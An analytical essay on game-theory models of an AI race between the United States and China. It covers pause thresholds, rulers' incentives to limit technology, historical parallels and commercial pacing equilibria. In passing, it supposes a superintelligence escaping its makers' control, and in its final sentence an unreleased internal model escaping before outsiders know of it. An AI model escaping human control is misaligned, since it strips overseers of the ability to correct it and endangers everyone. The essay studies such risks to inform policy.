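A country's probability of winning, *P*, is one half when it is level with its rival. *P* rises with the country's lead and moves back toward one half as uncertainty, σ, grows. Racing while the rival pauses multiplies the country's odds of winning by e^*b*, where *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If σ is 0.1, *b* is 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

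Roussel and colleagues derive four thresholds from these definitions. Each is the smallest value of *C* at which a country prefers to pause, given what its rival does. The two right-hand columns give the formulas' values when *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Choice | Smallest *C* | At parity | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if follower pauses | [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
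| Follower pauses if leader pauses | [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *P* − 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Leader pauses if follower races | [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Follower pauses if leader races | [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × *P* − 1 | 8.9 | 13.4 |

If two countries at parity both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5 when a safe victory counts as 1. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but 15% of those victories end in catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. This falls below 0.5 once *C* passes about 1.6.

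Now suppose the rival races. If the country races too, it has a 42.5% chance of a safe victory, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If it pauses, its chance of a safe victory drops to 18%, while the risk of catastrophe falls only to about 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. The country will therefore pause alone only if *C* reaches about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues describe three possible "worlds" at parity, depending on *C*. When *C* is below 1.6, the countries are in Preemption, and each races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, a trust dilemma in which each country pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. It needs to be about 79% sure if *C* is 2, but only about 48% sure if *C* is 3. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, and each pauses whatever the other does.

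### What a lead changes

With a gap of 0.1, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both countries pause and a 92% chance if it races alone. The follower has a 27% chance if both pause and a 62% chance if it races alone. Racing therefore gains the follower 35 percentage points and the leader only 19, although both would run the same 15% risk after a victory. Because the follower gives up more by pausing, it joins a mutual pause only when *C* is above about 2.8, while the leader joins when *C* is above about 0.4.

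If *C* is 2 for both, the leader would like a mutual pause but the follower will race, so the leader races too. The gap makes agreement harder here than at parity, where a mutual pause is stable at the same *C*. But the gap makes agreement easier once *C* passes 4.3, because the leader then pauses whatever the follower does. The follower can foresee this and pauses too, because *C* is already above 2.8. At parity, the two would still need to trust each other at that level of fear.

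With a bigger lead, Subversion becomes possible, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The leader is far enough ahead that it would probably win anyway, and the follower has little chance unless it cuts corners. Under the formulas, this requires a gap of at least 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, it happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

If the United States is the leader, mutual restraint depends mainly on how much China's leaders fear loss of control. American fear alone would not be enough unless it changed their minds. It is much harder to say which column of the table describes the two countries today. The gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and economic size into a number without a unit, and Roussel and colleagues give no way to convert a lead of several months into that number.

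### How far to trust the thresholds

A "pause" in this model is closer to pacing than to a moratorium in the usual sense. Even when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, perfectly safely, and wins whatever supremacy it brings. This makes mutual restraint look more attractive to a state that hopes to win.

Suppose instead that pausing means stopping entirely, and that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each country. A country that races alone is now certain to win, so it prefers a mutual halt only if *C* is above about 2.3, up from 1.6. No value of *C* would justify stopping alone if the rival is then certain to win, because the country would give up its chance of victory without reducing the 15% risk. The exception is if a second racer would make the winner less careful.

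The treatment of uncertainty has a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it, so σ really measures how much luck affects who wins. Raising it to 0.2 lowers the parity thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on the outcome. A smaller winner's advantage also helps. With *W* at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

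The 15% risk is an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues support with surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disastrous outcomes. But such surveys measure how dangerous researchers think advanced AI is overall, while the 15% in the model is the risk that racing adds to careful development, which is assumed to carry no risk. If racing added a 5% risk and brought the same gain in speed, *C* would have to exceed 6.8 for a mutual pause to be stable at parity. In the paper's own formula, the threshold rises only to 2.9, because *s* also determines how much speed a country gains by racing, so a country that takes less risk gains less speed.

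The model also has the countries play only once, so neither can respond when it sees the other racing. It ends the race with the first superintelligence, even though the loser might go on to build a dangerous one of its own. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. Their assumption that both countries have the same *C* matters more. At parity, the lower of the two governments' estimates determines whether they race, so both race if one government's *C* is 5 and the other's is 1. Neither government can see the other's estimate.

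### Whether leaders fear loss of control enough

*C* is how bad leaders believe the harm would be, relative to how much they value victory. With *W* at 1, a *C* of 1.6 means that falling from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as falling from victory to defeat. That threshold seems easy to meet if catastrophe means extinction. But a leader who thinks that rule by a foreign enemy is as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might reason this way, as some did in the Cold War under the slogan "Better dead than Red".

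Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger of unrestrained AI development is rising. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Members of the public expressed similar worries in polls. The Biden administration then required developers to share the results of safety tests, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of safety institutes.

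This shows that more people take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that *C* has risen for the two governments that matter. Most of it comes from Western researchers, companies and voters. Much of it also concerns how likely a catastrophe is, which is part of *s* in the model, rather than how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against victory. The same progress that makes AI more frightening may also make victory look more valuable. Because *C* is measured against the value of victory, it could fall even as fear grows.

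American policy has also changed since 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that government cuts in early 2025 led to the dismissal of most federal employees working on AI, including AI safety. Concern inside the companies has kept growing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that the July 2026 call to pace the frontier came from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. According to the philosophy teacher's essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, has mentioned loss of control in a speech. But Amodei and Musk do not decide what governments do, and the teacher is unsure what to make of Xi's remark.

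In *The Suicide Region*, Tan describes the United States and China as accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that this happens because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while loss of control is a future one. Its model gives each country a payoff equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone is therefore always worse off in the model, but only because the payoff leaves out catastrophe. The point about timing is more persuasive, since a minister who has to answer for this year's gap with China may discount a disaster that might happen under a successor.

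Heavy investment does not prove that the two governments are already racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, since its public statements and actions do not suggest that it aims to get there before the United States. They add that Washington has let Nvidia sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would hardly do if winning were its top priority. If they are right, the two countries would need only to avoid starting a race through the security dilemma, which is easier than persuading a rival to abandon one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point but take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

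Self-interest can also support smaller steps when *C* is too low for a pause. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful.

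## The case that governments will limit AI to protect their own rule

Rulers want to stay in power, and a technology that makes their country richer or safer may also make them easier to remove. If so, they have a personal reason to limit the technology, and that reason does not depend on what a rival country does. The arguments so far leave out this motive because they are based on the assumption that a government and its country have the same interests.

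In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, racing is always worth one point more than restraint. Suppose country A's rulers think that unrestrained AI would weaken their hold on power, and that avoiding this is worth two points to them. If B restrains, A now gets 5 points for restraint and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 3 for restraint and 2 for racing, so A restrains either way. If B still has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it races and wins. If B has the payoffs of the trust dilemma, it restrains too, because it can now expect A to restrain. One government's fear for its own position could therefore lead both countries to restrain AI without a treaty, or it could let the rival win.

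### A party that wants to stay in control

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made this argument about China in a 2024 interview with CNBC, which Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* reprints. He said the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist", because it wants to be in control. As evidence, he retold Elon Musk's story of warning Chinese officials at a meeting in early 2023 that a superintelligence would control China in place of the Communist Party. Tegmark said that some of the officials had not thought of this, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month.

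The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand, governments seldom write regulations in a month, and these regulations covered generative AI but did not stop anyone from trying to build AGI.

Tegmark expects the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, purely to protect themselves. The two would then share an interest in stopping everyone else, such as North Korea, and would push other countries into a moratorium. Tegmark adds a claim about motive to the loss-of-control argument, which he also makes in his essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that a party that prizes control will find losing it especially bad. The argument works only if China's leaders believe they could not control AGI, because if they think they could, their desire for control is a reason to build it.

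The Economist (2026) described a different danger in an August editorial, "Why AI is a risk to Communist China". Even AI that works as its makers intend could cause social tension if it removes jobs faster than the workforce shrinks. Stenlund (2026), in *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti*, a Swedish summary of the editorial, reports that youth unemployment in China is already about 15% and that more than 300 million people work in the gig economy. The Economist thinks China is particularly exposed because an authoritarian government depends on stability for its legitimacy. Chinese economists have discussed taxing AI companies or paying a form of basic income, but Xi Jinping has opposed extensive welfare.

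In Stenlund's account, the editorial warns of a danger to the party but doesn't predict that the party will hold AI back, and much of what it describes suggests it won't. China's leaders see AI as a remedy for a shrinking workforce, and the authorities have urged local governments and state companies to put thousands of humanoid robots to work by the end of 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that Beijing feared chatbots' answers could lead people to question party rule, according to Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025). The report added that the government considers AI crucial to the economy and the armed forces.

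Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, disagreed with Tegmark in the CNBC article. She would not count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory system that would limit its deployment inside the country but not its development.

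The internet is a good precedent for how China could handle the dangers that The Economist and the Wall Street Journal describe. China let an enormous internet industry grow while it blocked the parts that threatened the party, and it can filter a chatbot's answers in much the same way. The internet is a poorer precedent for the danger Tegmark describes, a system that nobody, including Chinese regulators, could control.

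### The political replacement effect

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that rulers may block a useful technology when it threatens their hold on power. Rulers who expect to keep power should welcome technology that makes their country richer, because they can tax the gains. Even a group that loses economically could use its political power to take a share. But new technology may also enrich rivals, gather discontented workers in cities, or unsettle arrangements that the ruler has learned to manage. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers after they have fallen, so they may prefer a poorer country that they still govern. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

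In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a random cost. As a share of output, this cost averages μ if the ruler allowed the technology and γμ if the ruler blocked it. So μ measures how entrenched the ruler is, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much the technology weakens that entrenchment.

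Any successor would introduce the technology. Citizens whose ruler has blocked it therefore have an extra reason to want a new one, worth α − 1. The ruler survives with probability ½ + μ after allowing the technology and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking it, with both figures kept between 0 and 1. Since the ruler's revenue grows with output, the ruler allows the technology when

α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

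Suppose the technology raises output by 10% and halves the ruler's protection, so α is 1.1 and γ is 2. The value of each choice is the chance of survival multiplied by output.

| Entrenchment, μ | Survival if allowed | Survival if blocked | Value of allowing | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 85% | 100% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
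| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A ruler with no protection allows the technology, because citizens would be even quicker to remove a ruler who blocked it. A fully secure ruler also allows it, because it poses no threat to their rule. With these numbers, only rulers whose level of protection is between about 0.17 and 0.41 block it. They have enough protection to withstand the resentment that blocking causes, but not the change that the technology would bring.

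Rulers are also more likely to block a new technology if they draw large incomes from the old order that the technology would not increase, or if their workforce is poorly educated and so gains less from new industry. Neither condition fits China especially well, since it has a large technical workforce and its leaders expect AI to raise productivity.

It is harder to say how entrenched the Communist Party is. Heavy censorship might show that the party is secure, because it can suppress opposition, or that it is afraid, because it thinks it has to. The model predicts opposite policies in each case. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves called for better measures of political competition. Without one, someone could fit the theory to almost any Chinese policy after the fact.

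The model's prediction that elected leaders never block anything when competition is fierce depends on its assumption that every citizen shares in the extra output. If voters expect AI to take their jobs and enrich somebody else, a leader who fears losing an election has a reason to limit it.

### What a foreign threat changes

Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign power that may invade, and is more likely to succeed if the country is technologically behind. Without this threat, the ruler in the third row of the table blocks the technology. If the chance of a successful invasion is 20% when the ruler blocks the technology and 12% when the ruler allows it, blocking is worth 0.80 and allowing about 0.82, so the ruler now allows it.

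Some rulers still block the technology despite the foreign threat. With these numbers, the range in which they block it shrinks from 0.17–0.41 to about 0.26–0.33. But the model assumes that a technology adds as much to a country's defence as to its output. If AI adds far more to military power than to the economy, as Aschenbrenner believes, a foreign threat should discourage blocking much more.

Rivalry between states is a serious problem for the idea that domestic fear will restrain them. Tegmark's claim is about a world without the United States, where the replacement effect applies in full. In the actual world, the more each government fears its rival's AI, the less it can let fear of its own citizens limit its AI development.

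Chinese policy seems to have followed this pattern. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Communist Party uses technology for growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China favoured economic stimulus and flexible regulation so that its companies could catch up. If the pattern holds, the wider American lead of late 2026 should make Beijing less inclined to restrict its developers.

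Conversely, if two governments agreed to slow down and could each see that the other was complying, the foreign threat would shrink and their domestic reasons for caution would count for more. Fear of replacement may therefore help sustain mutual restraint even if it is too weak to start it.

The danger Tegmark describes, a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control, is a partial exception. Allowing railways helped a nineteenth-century emperor resist invasion, but an escaped superintelligence would not protect its makers. A foreign threat therefore gives leaders a reason to build one only if they think they have a reasonable chance of controlling it.

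### Railways

The best historical evidence for the replacement effect comes from two empires whose rulers distrusted railways. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials feared that factories would create an urban working class carrying revolutionary ideas, and some preferred to keep people on the land. Austria got its first steam line only after Francis died in 1835, and policy did not change substantially until after the revolution of 1848.

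Russian officials under Nicholas I (ruled 1825–1855) feared that industry would concentrate discontented workers in cities and that railways would let them move around. Landowners also stood to lose their power and the large incomes they drew from serf labour. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that Russian industrial output per person in 1860 was one eighth of Britain's.

Then Russia lost the Crimean War. Alexander II concluded that the country's backwardness left it open to foreign attack, and he freed the serfs and began a large programme of railway building. His predecessor's officials had been right about the danger at home, because industrialisation brought unrest in the cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905. Russia's rulers accepted that risk once they had seen that falling behind could lead to military defeat.

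Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of these cases speculative. They chose a handful of countries to illustrate the theory, and poverty or geography may explain some of the delay. Russia also built more than the one railway line they count under Nicholas, since a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837 and a much longer one to Moscow in 1851. But the officials' stated reasons are good evidence that rulers sometimes block technology because they fear losing power.

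Prussia is perhaps a closer parallel to China's position on AI. In the first half of the nineteenth century, its government distrusted railways and industry in general but made an exception for industry with military uses. It could accept new technology selectively.

### Firearms in Japan

Japan is the most famous example of a state that turned away from a weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought gunsmiths under official control and ordered fewer guns, partly because a peasant with a gun could kill a trained samurai. Perrin took this as proof that a society can choose to give up an advanced weapon.

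Historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Regional lords also kept guns. Demand for new weapons would have fallen even without a government policy, because the civil wars had ended. It is safer to say that Japan stopped improving its guns and its government monitored who had them than to say that Japan abandoned them.

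Even this limited restraint depended on the absence of a foreign enemy. For over two centuries no outside power seriously threatened to invade, so the shoguns risked little by keeping old-fashioned guns. A single regime also held authority over the whole country. The United States and China are in nearly the opposite position, since each faces the other as a rival and no government has authority over both.

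Japan's shoguns restricted foreign trade too, which Acemoglu and Robinson interpret as an attempt to prolong the shoguns' rule. That policy collapsed after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. Japan industrialised quickly, but its new rulers kept much of the industry in the hands of a few wealthy families close to the government and adopted a constitution that left a small elite in charge. This let them accept the technology without the political change that might have come with it.

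### AI that strengthens rulers

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that new technology never makes a ruler harder to remove, except by making citizens richer. This is plausible for railways but probably wrong for software that can recognize a protester's face in a crowd. A ruler who gains both revenue and security from a technology has no reason to block it.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this on facial recognition in China. They combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Among these contracts, they identified 28,023 public-security contracts with companies that make facial-recognition AI.

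Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so they also looked only at unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

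It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because the police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures reacted to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, and the reduction was more than half where they had also bought surveillance cameras. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services had no clear effect, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases, because only two of the four main estimates for police AI alone are significant at the 5% level.

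The contracts, which the party funded out of fear of unrest, also helped the companies develop AI faster. Within two years of its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of the additional products were for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. Their data also end before ChatGPT's release. Facial recognition identifies people, but it doesn't talk to them about politics or do their jobs, so the finding does not apply to language models as a whole.

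The AI models that worry the Chinese Communist Party can also help it find and remove material it sees as a threat. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a censorship system that spans public bodies and private companies and now relies on powerful AI. *Beijing built the world's greatest AI cage. Now it's trapped inside*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that AI lets the state watch more people with less effort and shape chatbots' output in real time.

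*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that AI is unlikely to make rulers secure. People who are afraid hide what they think, so a system trained on their behaviour learns from evasive and censored data. It will also flag innocent people, which does the government some political damage. These problems are a good reason to doubt that AI can guarantee the party's survival, but a weaker reason to expect the party to buy less of it, because a government that distrusts its information may respond by collecting more.

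### What a ruler would limit and what it would speed up

A government that cares most about stability has little reason to treat all AI alike. It would speed up AI development for surveillance and censorship to protect itself at home, and for the military to protect itself from foreign threats. But it would restrict what public chatbots can discuss.

It is less clear whether a government protecting its own rule would limit automation. Replacing workers raises output and tax revenue, but it can also create a large group of aggrieved people. Such a government would probably let automation proceed where workers are scarce and slow it where layoffs might cause protests. In October 2026, China's State Council told local governments to be careful about deploying AI in labour-intensive industries, though Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, judges that policy still strongly favours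 the spread of AI.

Nearly all of these limits concern deployment. The research behind a chatbot that the party would censor also improves the tools it wants, so slowing frontier development would leave the party less protected. It would have a strong domestic reason to slow development only if its leaders came to believe that they could not control the resulting AI, or that one of their own companies or generals might use it against them.

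The second fear would more likely lead to a state takeover than to a moratorium. Like Japan's rulers after 1868, the party could confine the most powerful systems to a few developers that it trusts and supervises closely. This would not slow the race by itself, and state money might speed it up. But a later limit on development would have to bind fewer companies.

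## How a lead, secrecy and time change the race

The number of developers affects how dangerous a race is and how hard it is to regulate. In the models discussed so far, two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams, each of which decides how careful to be.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Every precaution therefore lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a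 disaster if *e* is 1. The model leaves out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The size of µ determines how much skipping precautions helps a team win. Skipping all of them adds only 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes who wins if µ is 10. If µ is close to zero, the teams are nearly equal and the only equilibrium is for them to take no precautions.

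Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

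*s* = µ/(*en*),

up to the maximum of 1. Doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level once it is below that maximum.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes large risks because it would otherwise have little chance of winning, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance. If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but how careful it is depends on its lead over the second. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller, because with any more precautions the second team could gain by overtaking it. The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas.

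| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity makes these races more dangerous, and so does any information about capability. Adding teams usually does too, but it can also lower the risk. If *e* is 0.5, µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

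Complete ignorance is the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. It is no longer possible, because public benchmarks now rank the leading models. States can still choose whether to reveal the rest of their capability or keep it secret, and the last row of the table shows that revealing it is sometimes safer.

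### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In that model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)).

(The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, luck alone decides the winner. If *m* is 6, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

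Revealing both states' capabilities makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has little to fear. If they turn out to be close, both cut corners on safety. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Luck matters most between close rivals. When the outcome depends more on luck, cutting corners helps each of them much less, so both quickly become more careful.

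Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about production. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented much of this race. In October 1957, however, information spurred a race, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close in space technology. The United States made its own delayed satellite project a priority and launched four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race.

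These cases show that a state's beliefs about its rival affect how hard it competes. They are weaker evidence that competition makes a state careless, because the missile race was mostly about how many missiles each side had, and a failed satellite launch endangers few people.

The Manhattan Project fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and American scientists had begun to conceal their work. The United States later tested the first bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capability will help most while the way forward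 is uncertain, but that openness may become dangerous near the end of the race.

In the basic model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can also cause one after the race is won, both states choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This is a serious problem for superintelligence, since people could lose control of the second system as well as the first.

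### How large a lead is safest

A large lead that both sides know about reduces the danger in these two models, but other work is less reassuring. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is weak, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But in a race between bitter enemies, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research.

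A leader may also be able to trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, by offering access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. When being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. China was never likely to accept such terms while its best models trailed American ones by only a few months, and even a wider American lead might not be enough if Chinese leaders expected to close it.

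### When pacing pays more than racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company sets its development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), and its capability *A* grows at that speed.

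A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither company's capability is above the threshold. Once the more capable company passes it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk per year, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

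Until a disaster happens, a company with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*),

where α is greater than β. A company's own progress increases its profit, and its rival's progress reduces it by a smaller proportion. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace along the safety threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk.

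Let *r* be the rate at which the companies discount future profits. Pacing together forever is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) for each unit of current profit. Racing together is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)), where λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Comparing the two shows that pacing pays at least as much as racing when

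λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right side is the extra profit growth the companies get if both race. If racing makes profits grow 5 percentage points faster each year, pacing together is better when the effective hazard is at least 5% a year.

In their numerical case, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2, β to 1, *r* to 3, *g* to one half and λ to 0.9, but do not specify a unit of time. If the unit is ten years, the companies discount profits at 30% a year and the effective hazard is 9% a year. Pacing together is then worth 4 times a company's current annual profit, and racing together about 3.45 times.

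Even so, both companies may race. Racing is an equilibrium if neither company would slow down alone, and one that did would give up its own growth while its rival's progress continued to hurt it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is higher than the level at which pacing becomes an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard, λ | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
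| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 5–10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

At 9% a year, the companies are in the middle range, which resembles a trust dilemma. Suppose one company is at the safety threshold and its rival is a year behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up in two years. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to race too, slowing down is worth 3.40 times the leader's current annual profit, slightly less than the 3.45 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival slows down instead, slowing down is worth about 3.70 to the leader.

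In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it draws level with the leader. The leader races until it reaches a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until the follower or the threshold catches up. If that distance is zero, the leader stops at once. If safety is too far behind, the leader never stops, because it would give up too much growth by waiting and existing AI would remain dangerous in the meantime. A leader that does stop expects to lose its lead. Aschenbrenner proposes almost the opposite. He wants the United States to keep its lead and negotiate once China cannot win.

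Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard above the threshold is constant and *g* rises from one half to three quarters, the two cutoffs in the example fall to 2.5% and 5%. A hazard of 9% is then enough to rule out a full race. Government money for safety research could therefore change companies' incentives even without a rule that limits their speed. Patience also helps if the hazard grows during the race, because patient companies care more about the later, more dangerous years.

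*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models companies and suggests only in a footnote that its results might apply to the United States and China. A government should care about its citizens' lives as well as lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses would make pacing easier. But a company that falls behind can still earn money, while a government may fear that it could not survive a rival's military lead. The model also assumes that profits grow smoothly, which poorly describes a race in which a small lead might suddenly become decisive.

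### Progress that a rival cannot see

The analysis so far has assumed that each company can see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a company keeps a new model hidden until it deploys it after a fixed lag. A company that breaks an understanding to pace development can then build a lead before its rival responds.

Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 9% a year, pacing remains an equilibrium if the lag is no longer than about six years. At 6% a year, the limit falls to about ten and a half months. Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag is, and below 5% it never is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let evaluators such as METR observe their internal research, which would shorten or remove the lag.

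These figures probably understate the risk of secrecy. In the model, a hidden system earns no profit and creates no risk until its release. But companies use unreleased models in their own research, so a hidden lead could grow faster, and an internal system could escape control before outsiders knew it existed.

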